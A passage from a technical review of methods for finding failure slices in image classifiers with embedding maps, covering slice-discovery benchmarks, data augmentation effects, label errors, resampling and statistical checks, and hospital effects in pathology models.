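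InfEmbed can also list the training images that most increased the loss on a slice. In one test, Wang and colleagues added a mark, such as a stripe, to all the training X-rays from one age group but to none of the test X-rays. The worst slice consisted of test images from that age group, and about 80 per cent of the training images that most increased its loss carried the mark. Since every training image from the group had the mark, the test doesn't show whether the mark or some other feature of the group increased the loss.

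### Vision-language models and newer benchmarks

Newer methods describe or propose groups using models that handle both images and text. *FailureAtlas* (2025) describes a shift from clustering embeddings, which often produces groups without a clear theme, to tagging images and then grouping them by tag. *GH-ESD* (2025), a paper from Apple, goes further by having a language model suggest likely failures, then finding matching objects in the images and checking statistically whether errors increase. It also introduces a benchmark of slices that experts defined from failures in locating and outlining objects, but not in classifying whole images.

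Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, still begin with clusters. They take embeddings from a CLIP-type model and subtract each class's average, so the remainder mostly reflects the surroundings. They then reduce the result to ten dimensions with UMAP, cluster it, and ask GPT-5 mini to describe ten images from each cluster in five words.

They disturbed each of 887 dog photographs with artificial snow, rain, motion blur or one of two kinds of black-out. Accuracy fell from 90 to 38 per cent. The five disturbances were clearly visible in the embeddings, but the method returned only three clusters. One contained the snow and rain, one contained most of the images with black bars, and one combined the blur with the other black-out. The test shows that the method can sort types of disturbance, but because every photograph was disturbed, it doesn't show that the method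 can pick out a few disturbed photographs among many clean ones.

On the undisturbed dog photographs, the method did not assign 53 per cent of the images to any cluster. The cluster with the lowest accuracy, 71 per cent, had only 14 images, so a few mistakes account for the difference from the overall 90 per cent. On 289 pictures of military vehicles from three videos, the clusters mostly matched the videos. Alblas and colleagues concluded that they could have learned the same thing from existing records of where the pictures came from.

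Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object to descriptions from outside models because those models have no access to the classifier's reasoning. For example, Domino offered "man" as an explanation for some misclassified photographs of women. Their method works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict nameable concepts, such as "medium size", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. It groups the misclassified images by their concept scores and reports which concepts define each group.

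The comparison used four datasets with known slices, such as waterbirds photographed on land. On ordinary networks, Domino's precision-at-10 ranged from 0.44 to 0.75, while Spotlight's never exceeded 0.25, about the same as plain clustering that ignored errors. CB-SLICE scored between 0.78 and 1.00 on concept bottleneck models, but it had an advantage because the concept lists for at least two of the datasets included the feature that defined the known slices, such as the background behind the birds.

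Spotlight had done well on SpotCheck, where the failures were total and Plumb and colleagues had tuned it on similar cases. On the waterbird data, the failures were only partial, and the network still classified about 80 per cent of the landbirds on water correctly. The ranking of methods evidently depends on how the benchmark creates its failures.

### Whose embedding to use

An embedding map can use the classifier's own embeddings or those of an outside model such as CLIP. CLIP's map of a set of photographs is the same for every classifier, except for the colours marking each classifier's errors. This map can show where a classifier fails, but not which images the classifier treats as similar.

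The classifier's own embeddings have the opposite weakness, because training may have removed the difference that matters. d'Eon and colleagues give the example of a network that tells waterbirds from landbirds by the background. Its embeddings would mostly encode the background, so Spotlight could not separate the types of bird. They warn that finding no failures in such embeddings may be falsely reassuring.

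The experiments support both concerns. In Domino's tests on photographs, the classifier's own embeddings scored almost 15 percentage points below CLIP's in precision-at-10. An outside model trained only on images did as well as CLIP, so the advantage did not depend on language. The gap between the classifier's embeddings and CLIP's was much smaller for correlation slices. A network that relies on chest drains has to represent them, so its embeddings should separate X-rays with drains from those without. It has less need to separate a rare subclass from the rest of its class, as Nguyen and Kornblith's results also suggest.

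On SpotCheck, by contrast, the classifier's own embeddings worked better than CLIP's. When Plumb and colleagues swapped them in and kept the rest of Domino, the discovery rate rose from 0.64 to 0.80. They suggest that CLIP, which was trained on pictures from the web, is less suited to drawings of squares and circles. The same concern applies to X-rays or military vehicles.

Both maps are worth checking. If a failing group is compact on both, the classifier's embeddings may well reflect the failure. If it is compact only on the outside map, the images still share something visible, but the classifier may not represent it.

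### From planted to natural failures

The way experimenters plant a failure may make it easier to find. In SpotCheck, a network can learn the wrong labels only by distinguishing the mislabelled combination from all the others. Its embeddings therefore probably separate the planted failure, which helps methods that use them. Many natural failures arise because a network has not learned some distinction, so its embeddings may not separate those failures from other images.

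Plumb and colleagues tried less drastic ways of planting failures in 50 configurations. The network learned all the intended failures in 36 configurations when they mislabelled half of the relevant images, but in only five when they mislabelled 30 per cent. Leaving the relevant images out of training never worked, because the networks still classified the unseen combinations correctly. Missing examples do cause failures with real photographs, which vary far more than these drawings, so SpotCheck's results provide little evidence about failures caused by missing examples.

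Experimenters can also plant only the failures that their labels can describe. A natural failure may combine lighting, pose and background in a way that no label records. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that even in the planted cases on MS-COCO, a smaller, unlabelled slice may have caused most of the errors.

Plumb and colleagues also looked at maps of ordinary classifiers for failures that earlier studies had reported. Many were visible, including blond men in a dataset of celebrity faces and ties without people in MS-COCO. The ties appeared in several places, with cats wearing ties in their own group. Frisbees without dogs or people looked more like scattered outliers than a cluster, and a reported failure on tiger cats did not show up. Because they knew what to look for, these results show that many natural failures are visible in the maps, but not that someone without that knowledge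 would notice them.

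## Experiments on data augmentation

Nearly all modern classifiers train on augmented images, and augmentation can create patterns on an embedding map that look like failures. Four different things can happen, and they call for different responses:

- Someone plots augmented copies beside the originals, and the copies of each photograph form an island. This is a fault of the picture, and the classifier may be fine.
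- Training on augmented images removes a difference, such as colour or position, from the embeddings. This is a true property of the network, which may or may not cause errors.
- Software crops and resizes images one way in training and another way in testing. The resulting errors belong to the whole system, and correct preparation may cure them.
- An augmentation changes an image so much that its label no longer fits, and the network gets worse at some classes. This is a model failure caused by training.

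### Islands of copies

Suppose someone makes 50 slightly altered copies of each of 1,000 photographs and runs t-SNE on all 51,000 embeddings with a perplexity of 30, which means about 30 effective neighbours per point. Every point then has 50 close neighbours from the same photograph. Because this is more than 30, t-SNE narrows each point's bell curve until nearly all of the point's affinity falls on these neighbours.

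For example, suppose the squared distances from a point to its companions are evenly spaced from 1 to 5, and every point from another photograph is at least 5 units away, a squared distance of 25. A perplexity of 30 requires 2σ² to be about 0.98. A point from another photograph gets at most exp(−24 / 0.98), or about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, of the nearest companion's weight. All 50,949 such points together receive less than a ten-millionth of the affinity. UMAP's default of 15 neighbours has a similar effect, because all 15 are companions and so no link in the neighbour graph joins one photograph to another.

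The map therefore shows about 1,000 islands, even if the classifier is perfect. Almost nothing pulls one island towards another, so their arrangement reveals little about which photographs are similar. Some of the usual checks don't detect this problem. The islands reappear with every random seed, and the nearest neighbours in the full embedding space match them because the copies really are close together. Colouring the points by source photograph exposes the problem, and projecting only one version of each photograph removes it.

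Copies also inflate the apparent number of errors. If the classifier gets one photograph and its 50 copies wrong, the map shows a tight group of 51 errors that looks like a slice but is evidence about only one photograph.

Near-duplicates already present in a collection can have the same effect. In *Unsupervised visualization of image datasets using contrastive learning*, Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2022) mapped CIFAR-10 and noticed a suspiciously dense, stripe-like cluster among the cars. It contained 163 almost identical pictures of three cars. An earlier search for near-duplicates had found only 55 in that class.

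### Differences that training removes

Training with random recolouring gives a network little reason to keep a car's colour in its embedding. Böhm and colleagues' method, t-SimCNE, takes this idea to its limit. It uses no labels, and trains a network to place pictures directly on a plane so that two augmented versions of a picture, i and j, land close together. The network minimises

−log [(1 + D_ij²)⁻¹ / Σ_k (1 + D_ik²)⁻¹]

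where D is distance on the plane and the sum runs over all the other augmented pictures in the batch. The curve is the heavy-tailed one from t-SNE, but the choice of augmentations now determines which points count as neighbours. On the finished CIFAR-10 map, a picture's 15 nearest neighbours predicted its class correctly 89 per cent of the time. For a t-SNE map of the raw pixels, the figure was 33 per cent.

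Although the augmentations included random recolouring, Böhm and colleagues found separate clusters of metallic cars, more colourful cars and bright red cars, and some of the horses were also arranged by colour. DINOv3, a 2025 model trained to give different crops of an image similar embeddings, also retained differences in size. *Playing with Vision Embeddings* reports that one direction in the model's embeddings responded most to a single large strawberry, and another to small or numerous ones. The list of training augmentations is therefore not enough to tell which differences the embeddings have lost.

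Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, measured the loss directly. For an image with penultimate-layer embedding h and a transformed version with embedding h′, they defined

invariance = (b − d(h, h′)) / b

where d is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two embeddings, and b is the distance between the embeddings of two randomly chosen images, one of them transformed. A score of 1 means that the transformation has no effect on the embedding's direction. A score of 0 means that it moves the embedding as far as swapping the picture for an unrelated one.

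ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet reached 63.5 per cent accuracy without augmentation and 70.1 per cent with random resized cropping, which cuts out a random piece of each training image and resizes it to a fixed size. Randomly shifting the images without resizing them gave 69.1 per cent, most of the gain from cropping. But the standard combination of crops and flips made the embeddings only slightly less sensitive to position and barely affected their sensitivity to size.

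The photographs had a larger influence than augmentation. Even without augmentation, training made the embeddings less sensitive to position, colour and lighting, and more sensitive to rotation, than those of an untrained network. If red and blue cars are mixed on a map, colour augmentation is therefore only one possible reason. Another is that the training photographs showed cars of every colour.

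Whether such a loss causes errors depends on the classes. A classifier can ignore colour when separating cars from lorries, but needs it to separate ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. Some designers choose their augmentations accordingly. For example, *RePercENT* (2026), a method for learning from several kinds of data, leaves out changes of hue and saturation because colour can be essential to the figurative language in its data.

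### Different preparation in training and testing

In a common ImageNet recipe, random resized cropping takes a crop covering between 8 and 100 per cent of each training image and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) points out that the average crop covers 54 per cent. For testing, the recipe instead shrinks the whole image until its shorter side is 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224. Training crops usually cover less of the image than test crops do, so objects in them look larger.

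Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, calculated the difference. For a square image,

size in testing / size in training = σ × 256 / 224

where σ is the square root of the share of the image that the training piece covers. The average σ is about 0.71, so objects look about 0.8 times as large in testing as in training. For the smallest training pieces, the ratio is about a third.

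They then changed only the size of the test images, keeping the weights of a trained ResNet-50 fixed. Accuracy rose from 77.0 per cent at 224 pixels to 78.4 per cent at 288, a net gain of about 700 correct classifications on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. At 448 pixels, accuracy fell to 76.6 per cent.

As a control, Touvron and colleagues trained another network on random crops of a fixed size. Its accuracy rose only from 74.6 per cent at 224 pixels to 75.2 per cent at 256, and was lower at the larger sizes they tried. They concluded that random resized cropping was the main cause of the mismatch, though the remaining gain suggests that it was not the only cause.

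Larger test images correct the apparent size of objects but also change the embeddings, because the network averages over more positions to compute its penultimate layer. The change is clearest with small images. At 64 pixels, 29.8 per cent of the embedding's values were zero, compared with 0.5 per cent at 224, and the final layer had not been trained on such values. Touvron and colleagues briefly retrained that layer, together with the normalisation step before the averaging, on images prepared as in testing. Accuracy then reached 79.0 per cent at 384 pixels.

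Later training recipes included a correction. For example, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, trained at 176 pixels and tested at 224. But anyone who makes a map can reintroduce the problem by cropping or resizing the images differently. If they combine two collections that were prepared differently, the map may separate them for that reason alone. It is worth running the same images through the preparation used in deployment, and then at one or two other sizes, before attributing a cluster of errors to the network's weights. If the errors disappear at another size, the preparation is the likely cause.

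### Classes that augmentation harms

An augmentation can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on particular classes. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with increasingly severe random crops, averaging results over 20 networks for each setting. As the smallest permitted crop shrank from the whole image to 8 per cent of it, average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68 to 46 per cent and on "academic gown" from 62 to 40 per cent.

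They suggested that the same crop can preserve the label of one class and destroy that of another. When they tested six existing networks on cropped images, some classes remained recognisable with 8 per cent of the image left, while recognition of others began to decline at about 50 per cent. If a crop from a photo of a barn spider shows only leaves, training on it teaches the network to label leaves as a barn spider.

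The harm can also carry over to new tasks. Balestriero and colleagues froze the ImageNet networks and trained only a new final layer on their embeddings, to recognise the 10,000 classes of iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Using random crops in the original training lowered accuracy on one class from 70 to 30 per cent. Because the final layer was new, the damage was probably in the embeddings. This class was a striking case among the 10,000, not a typical one.

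They tested each ImageNet class separately to see how many the crops harmed. For 26 of the 1,000 classes (2.6 per cent), they rejected the hypothesis that crops improved accuracy, at 99 per cent confidence. Chance alone would produce at most about 10 on average. The figure was 0.7 per cent for a vision transformer and zero for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional design. Weight decay, which keeps weights small and does not alter images, gave a figure of 15.3 per cent for ResNet-50. Poor accuracy on a class may therefore be caused by some other part of the training recipe.

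Kirichenko and colleagues showed that much of the apparent harm came from the labels. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, although many photographs fit several. When they remeasured the 50 classes with the largest drops in accuracy, using a corrected set that allows more than one label per image, the average drop shrank from 5 percentage points to 1. For barn spiders, the best-known example of harm, the strongest crops gave the best accuracy under the corrected labels. Some real harm remained, since 37 classes still lost more than 4 points, compared with 83 under the original labels.

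They also sorted the confusions that grew with stronger crops. About 53 per cent were between similar classes, such as "frying pan" and "wok", the pair distinguished by noodles in the activation atlas. Another 21 per cent involved objects that often appear together, such as academic gowns and mortarboards, and 16 per cent involved nearly identical classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The most worrying were the remaining 10 per cent, which were between unrelated classes, such as "bath towel" and "pillow".

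A close crop of a car can look like a picture of a wheel, but its label is still "car". The network therefore learns to classify wheels as "car", which lowers accuracy on the "wheel" class even though the misleading crops come from "car" images. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this explanation by changing which classes received milder crops.

| Crops used in training | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, 50 harmed classes |
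|---|---|---|
| Severe for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% |
| Mild for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% |
| None for the harmed classes, severe for the rest | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| Adjusted for the 50 classes that increasingly attracted wrong answers | 76.7% | 56.3% |

Sparing the harmed classes from augmentation, which Balestriero and colleagues had already tried without success, made their accuracy much worse. Adjusting the crops for classes like "car" recovered 2.4 points of the harmed classes' accuracy, with almost no loss in average accuracy. This supports the explanation, because changing the crops for one group of classes changed the accuracy of another. The gain may be slightly overstated, since Kirichenko and colleagues appear to have chosen the crop settings using the same validation images they used to measure it.

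### The paired test

Someone who suspects that augmentation explains a pattern can test the existing network before training a new one. The paired test compares each image with a transformed version of itself:

1. Choose a transformation, such as recolouring, that should leave the correct label unchanged, and apply it to each image.
2. Prepare both versions in the same way and record their embeddings, h and h′, from the layer used for the map.
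3. Divide the distance between h and h′ by the typical distance between different images. This gives the relative shift, which equals one minus Bouchacourt and colleagues' invariance if the distances are defined as they defined them.
4. Count how many other photographs are closer to h than h′ is.
5. Record the classifier's answer and logits for both versions.

The fourth step is useful because t-SNE and UMAP depend on near neighbours. Suppose recolouring a photograph moves its embedding by 2 units, and two photographs are typically 20 units apart. The relative shift is only 0.1, but if 40 other photographs lie within 2 units of the original, the recoloured version may still appear elsewhere on the map.

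Dahal, Murad and Rahimi (2025), in *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP*, applied nine transformations to 13,312 images and compared CLIP's embeddings before and after. Noise moved the embeddings most, while flips, elastic distortion and changes in brightness and contrast moved them least. This ranking partly reflects how strongly each transformation was applied. The noise had a standard deviation of 44 to 88 per cent of the full range of pixel values, which hides most of the picture, whereas brightness changed by at most 20 per cent. Dahal and colleagues did not check whether any classification changed, so their results show which transformations move the embeddings but not which ones cause errors.

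In *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (August 2026) compared shifts with errors. They applied dozens of augmentation techniques to images from CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a security company. They then searched for similar images using two embedding models, and counted a failure whenever the search returned an image from the wrong category. Their test uses a metamorphic relation, a software engineering term for a rule about how two related inputs should behave. In this case, a transformation that preserves an image's category should not change the category of the search results.

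Across the techniques, the distance between the original and altered embeddings had almost no correlation with failures (−0.03, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Some techniques that blend images moved the embeddings a long way but caused few failures. Adversarial changes moved one model's embeddings less than the other's but caused more failures in that model.

Mahalanobis distance was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.67. It measures how unusual an embedding is compared with the rest, giving more weight to movement in directions where embeddings rarely vary. Direction also matters in a classifier's final layer. De Silva and colleagues tested each technique at a single strength, and their correlations compare techniques, not individual images. Their results also concern search, so classifiers still need to be tested separately.

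The paired test has four possible outcomes for an image whose label still fits:

| Shift | Answer | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Unchanged | The network treats the two versions as alike. Copies may form an island, but this transformation has not exposed an error. |
| Small | Changed | The image is near a boundary between classes. The logits show how close the decision was. |
| Large | Unchanged | The map may separate the versions, but the difference does not decide the class. |
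| Large | Changed | The network is sensitive to the transformation. If the new answer is wrong, this may be part of a model failure. |

A changed answer can be an improvement, so the count should separate right answers that became wrong from wrong answers that became right. The test should also include images from outside the suspicious cluster. If recolouring changes 30 of 100 answers inside the cluster and 28 of 100 outside it, sensitivity to colour doesn't explain why the cluster stands out.

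A small shift with an unchanged answer can also occur because the network ignores a feature it needs. For example, a network that ignores colour would pass the test on every tomato but couldn't distinguish ripe ones from unripe ones. To detect this problem, the tester needs pairs of images that differ in colour and should get different labels.

### Retraining without the augmentation

The paired test shows how a network responds to a transformation but not whether augmentation caused that response. To find out, researchers can train the same design again with the suspect augmentation removed or weakened and everything else unchanged. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second network with milder augmentation and comparing, for each class, which of its images each network misclassifies and which other images each network wrongly assigns to it. Comparing only accuracy would have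 identified "wheel" but missed "car".

Testing an augmentation takes more than one new network, because networks trained from different random seeds vary in their errors and, as Nguyen and Kornblith found, can also group images differently. It is better to train several networks with the augmentation and several without, then compare the difference between the two sets with the variation within each. The map and the error rate need separate comparisons, because augmentation can affect one without affecting the other.

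If removing the augmentation consistently reduces errors on the slice, the augmentation caused at least some of them. If a cluster disappears from the maps but the errors remain, the augmentation shaped the embeddings without causing the failure. If both remain, the cause is more likely to be in the photographs, the labels or another training setting, such as weight decay. If errors increase, the augmentation had been helping.

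Removing an augmentation usually lowers overall accuracy, so a slice can get worse because the whole network has. Comparing the change on the slice with the change elsewhere helps to separate effects specific to the slice from this overall decline. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures uneven effects by the range of accuracies across classes, with and without augmentation. The range can also widen because the best class has improved, so readers still need the individual accuracies.

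Training more networks reduces the uncertainty from random seeds but not from having few test images. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the barn spider's fall of 22 percentage points amounts to 11 images. Averaging 20 networks gives a precise result for those 50 images, but testing whether it holds for barn spiders in general requires new ones.

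## Resampling and fresh data: tests for sampling artefacts

An embedding map shows only a sample of the images a classifier will process, and the choice of sample can create an apparent failure. It can change the map's layout, as when adding a single point hid two clusters in Bergam and colleagues' experiment. It can also change the measured error rates. A classifier that is equally accurate on every kind of image may seem to have a blindspot because of how people collected the images, labelled them or picked out a group.

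### Groups chosen for their errors

In the zebra example from Plumb and colleagues, the classifier is right about 90 per cent of the photographs of zebras with people. A search for errors returns only the other 10 per cent, so its accuracy on such photographs looks like zero. Because the search selected images that were misclassified, the group's error rate carries no information about the slice. Plumb and colleagues add that a random sample of misclassified images would also have a high error rate, even if the images had nothing in common.

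Grouping all the test images, right and wrong alike, avoids this problem, and Alblas and colleagues do so. But chance can still produce a bad-looking group. Suppose a map has 50 groups of 20 images, and the true error rate is 10 per cent everywhere. The probability of exactly k errors in one group is

C(20, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(20−k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from 20. Adding up the terms from k = 6 gives p = 0.011, so a group that the viewer named in advance has about a 1 per cent chance of showing six or more errors. The chance that at least one of the 50 groups does so is 1 − (1 − p)^50, or about 43 per cent.

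| Errors among 20 images | One group named in advance | At least one of 50 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 4.3% | 89% |
| 6 or more | 1.1% | 43% |
| 7 or more | 0.24% | 11% |
| 8 or more | 0.04% | 2% |

To keep false alarms to fewer than 5 per cent of such maps, a viewer would have to ignore any group with fewer than eight errors. That rule would also miss most real failures. A slice with a true error rate of 30 per cent, three times the normal rate, would show eight or more errors in 20 images only 23 per cent of the time.

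The table assumes that the groups were fixed before anyone looked at the errors. Someone who draws a boundary around a patch of red markers is in effect choosing among far more than 50 groups, so the risk of a false alarm is higher and hard to calculate.

Unequal group sizes make matters worse. With a true error rate of 10 per cent, the observed rate typically varies by about 7 percentage points in groups of 20 and about 2 points in groups of 200. If a program ranks groups by error rate, the small ones will tend to fill both the top and the bottom of the list. The worst cluster that Alblas and colleagues found among ordinary dog photographs had 14 images and four errors. At the overall error rate of 10 per cent, a cluster of 14 images chosen in advance would have four or more errors about 4 per cent of the time. Among 15 such clusters, the chance that at least one would have that many is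 about a half.

### Repeated images and chosen thumbnails

These calculations also treat the images as independent, which they aren't if several come from the same source. One slide of tissue can yield hundreds of small pictures, and many hospital patients have several X-rays. If n images come in sets of m, and the errors within a set have a correlation of ρ, the images are worth about as much as

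n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Sixty X-rays from 20 patients, three from each, are worth 30 if ρ is 0.5. They are worth only 20 if the classifier always gets a patient's X-rays all right or all wrong. The cautious choice is to count patients, just as one would count source photographs and not their augmented copies.

Near-duplicates can also hide failures. A classifier may get a test image right only because the image closely resembles one it was trained on. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve models for microscope images of tissue in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*. When they removed the similarity between training and test images, accuracy fell and varied more. An error-free region of a map is therefore more reassuring if its images don't closely resemble the training data.

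Thumbnails picked by hand can suggest a theme that a cluster doesn't have. If 30 of the 100 images in a cluster show people, it is easy to pick nine of them for a figure, but nine thumbnails drawn at random would all show people only about once in 133,000 draws. If a viewer suspects a theme beforehand and then finds it in all nine random thumbnails, they can be 95 per cent confident that at least about 70 per cent of the cluster shares it.

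### Wrong labels

When a label is wrong, a correct answer counts as an error. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3 per cent of labels are wrong on average across ten test sets, based on labels that an algorithm flagged and people then checked. The figure for ImageNet is higher. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues used trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 validation images. About 12 per cent of the original labels were incorrect, a third of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8 per cent showed nothing from any ImageNet class.

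One photograph had the label "Saharan horned viper" but showed a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same to non-experts. The annotators identified the snake by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. On a map, labelling mistakes like this can look just like model failures. If a network recognises sidewinders, the mislabelled ones will probably lie together among the other sidewinders, all marked as errors and sharing an obvious theme.

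Searching for errors concentrates such images. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the errors of many classifiers with the new ImageNet labels. Overall, 11.1 per cent of the original labels were wrong, setting aside images about which the annotators were unsure. Among the images that one ResNet-50 misclassified, the figure was 28 per cent, and among those that all 66 classifiers in one set misclassified, it was 61 per cent. Guo expresses the share of wrong labels among the missed images as

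θ = πc / f

where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole collection, f is the share of all images that every classifier misses, and c is the share of wrongly labelled images that every classifier misses. The 66 classifiers all missed 3.8 per cent of the images, so c is about 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111, or 21 per cent. The same calculation for correctly labelled images gives less than 2 per cent. A wrongly labelled image was therefore about twelve times as likely to end up in the group that looked hardest.

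Only 11 per cent of that group were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that every classifier misidentified, which are the cases someone looking for failures would want. A map coloured by one classifier's errors is closer to the ResNet-50 case, so on such a map of ImageNet, more than a quarter of the apparent errors may be labelling mistakes.

Relabelling has its own errors. Guo compared two independent relabellings of ImageNet, which agreed for only 86 per cent of images on whether the original label was right. Volkov and colleagues showed their annotators the predictions of other models and acknowledge that these may have influenced some decisions. People who check the labels in a suspicious cluster should therefore not see the classifier's predictions.

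### Confirming a failure on fresh images

Fresh images avoid the selection problem because the original errors play no part in choosing them. A test could go as follows:

1. Describe the suspicious group in words, precisely enough for someone else to decide whether a new image belongs to it.
2. Gather new images that fit the description, whether or not the classifier errs on them, and leave out near-duplicates.
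3. Gather a comparison set in the same way, such as zebras without people.
4. Ask people to check the labels without seeing the classifier's answers.
5. Run the classifier and estimate both error rates, with an interval for each.

The comparison set matters because new images may be harder in general. Guo notes that when researchers collected new test sets by ImageNet's original procedure, every model's accuracy fell. The labels of new images also need checking, because in one of these sets, ImageNet-V2, 67 per cent of the images that all 66 classifiers missed had wrong labels.

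The Clopper–Pearson interval is often used for error rates because it is valid even for small samples. If the classifier errs on 30 of 100 fresh images, the 95 per cent interval runs from 21 to 40 per cent. If it also errs on 10 of 100 comparison images, the interval for that set runs from 5 to 18 per cent. The 20-percentage-point difference has an interval of roughly 9 to 31 points, which is good evidence of a model failure because it excludes zero.

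A confidence interval calculated from the original group can be misleading. Six errors in 20 images give an interval of 12 to 54 per cent, which excludes 10 per cent. But in the example with 50 groups, every group had a true error rate of 10 per cent, and a group like this still appeared on 43 per cent of maps. The interval is valid only for a group chosen without regard to its errors, so it doesn't apply to the worst of 50 groups.

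If the fresh images show no excess of errors, the original pattern may have been due to chance, or the description may have missed the relevant feature. For example, the classifier may have trouble with fences, which happened to appear in the photographs with people. A new description needs its own fresh images, because testing many descriptions on the same images brings back the problem of multiple comparisons.

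New images can be hard to obtain, especially in medicine. Researchers can instead divide the collection before anyone looks at it, make the map from one part, and test the description on the other. All the images of one patient must go into the same part. Splitting the collection protects against chance patterns but not against problems that affect both parts, such as a consistent labelling mistake.

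### Resampling the test set

A difference between two groups can persist in fresh images even if it has little to do with the feature that defines the groups. Suppose a chest X-ray classifier wrongly reports "no finding" (no sign of disease) for 30 per cent of younger ill patients and 15 per cent of older ones, in both groups. If 80 per cent of the ill patients in group A are older, but only 40 per cent in group B, the overall error rates are 18 per cent for A and 24 per cent for B. If an analyst draws new samples in which half of the ill patients in each group are older, both rates become 22.5 per cent.

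In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) combined this kind of resampling with embedding plots. They studied networks that detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays, using two American collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. For each condition, they set the threshold for a positive answer to give a false positive rate of 20 per cent across all patients. Among Black patients in CheXpert, the rate was about 23 per cent for "no finding" and 16 per cent for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

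Earlier studies had raised the concern that such gaps reflected bias learned from the training data. But Black patients in CheXpert were also five to eight years younger on average than White and Asian patients, and 33 per cent of their scans showed an effusion, compared with 41 or 42 per cent for the other groups. Glocker and colleagues therefore drew new test sets from the existing images, with repetition, to balance the racial groups and control for age and the frequency of disease.

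The gap for "no finding" largely disappeared, and in CheXpert it seemed to disappear entirely, which suggests it came mainly from the mix of patients. The gap for pleural effusion remained, and Black patients had lower rates of true and false positives in both collections. In CheXpert they also had a lower AUC, which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen image with the condition above one without it. Changing the threshold can't raise the AUC, so the network was worse at detecting effusions in these patients.

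Resampling can balance only recorded characteristics. It also repeats images from small groups without adding new patients, so the results for those groups remain uncertain. Glocker and colleagues point out that it can't correct labels either. If doctors had systematically misdiagnosed one group, the balanced test set would contain the same mistakes.

### Encoded but not necessarily used

Glocker and colleagues then used PCA and t-SNE to plot the networks' 1,024-dimensional embeddings of the balanced test set. The images grouped by disease and, to some extent, by age, but showed no obvious pattern by race or sex. But when the researchers kept the network fixed and trained a new final layer to predict race from the embeddings, that layer reached an AUC of about 0.78 to 0.80, where 0.5 is chance.

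This result is weak evidence about how the network detects disease, because a network trained only on ImageNet's everyday photographs gave almost the same figures. Even a network with random weights reached 0.67 to 0.75. The images contain information about race, and many different calculations preserve some of it.

A clearly visible grouping need not affect the diagnosis. Glocker and colleagues trained another network to predict race, sex and disease together. Its PCA plots separated patients by sex along the first component, by disease mainly along the second and by race mainly along the third and fourth. These directions are at right angles, so a final layer can use the disease direction and give the others little weight, just as the two-number cat-and-dog classifier gave no weight to horizontal position. The network detected disease about as well as the original one. Glocker and colleagues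 caution that such plots may not reveal weak links between race and diagnosis, and their statistical tests found an association between Black patients and the score for pleural effusion.

### Maps that group by hospital

The same question arises in pathology, where laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently. Many recent systems build classifiers on the embeddings of a foundation model, a large network trained on varied images, often without labels. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, embedded 2,000 tissue patches with ten such models. They mapped each model's embeddings with t-SNE and coloured the points once by cancer type and once by medical centre. For most models, the points grouped more clearly by centre than by cancer type. For Phikon-v2, a point's position on the map was enough to predict its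 centre almost perfectly.

They checked this in the full embedding space with a robustness index. It is calculated from the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch, by dividing the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1 (1.2), while Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. As defined, the index also includes patches from the same slide, which match on both cancer type and centre and so pull the ratio towards 1.

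Later work found similar patterns. *PathoROB*, presented in June 2026, tests 20 models across 34 medical centres. The Berlin institute BIFOLD reports that the hospital could be identified from the embeddings with 88 to 98 per cent accuracy. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) measures the grouping with a silhouette index that treats each centre as a cluster.

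Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, measured how strongly the hospital shapes the embeddings. For each patch, they calculated

margin = (d_H − d_T) / (d_H + d_T)

where d_T is the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same tissue type from another hospital, and d_H is the average distance to the five nearest with a different tissue type from the same hospital. They left out patches from the same slide. If d_T is 0.2 and d_H is 0.3, the margin is 0.2, and the positive value means that tissue type matters more than hospital.

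On 20,400 patches from two hospitals, the nearest neighbours in the embeddings of all 20 models predicted the hospital with 91 to 100 per cent accuracy. The models' median margins ranged from −0.44 to 0.20, and 13 were positive, but in every model at least 9 per cent of the patches had a margin of zero or less. All the models encoded the hospital, but it influenced which images lay close together much more in some models than in others.

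Further training can reduce this influence. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that it made every model tested more robust. Phikon-v2's score rose from 0.47 to 0.84 on a newer, 0-to-1 version of the index.

### Testing for reliance

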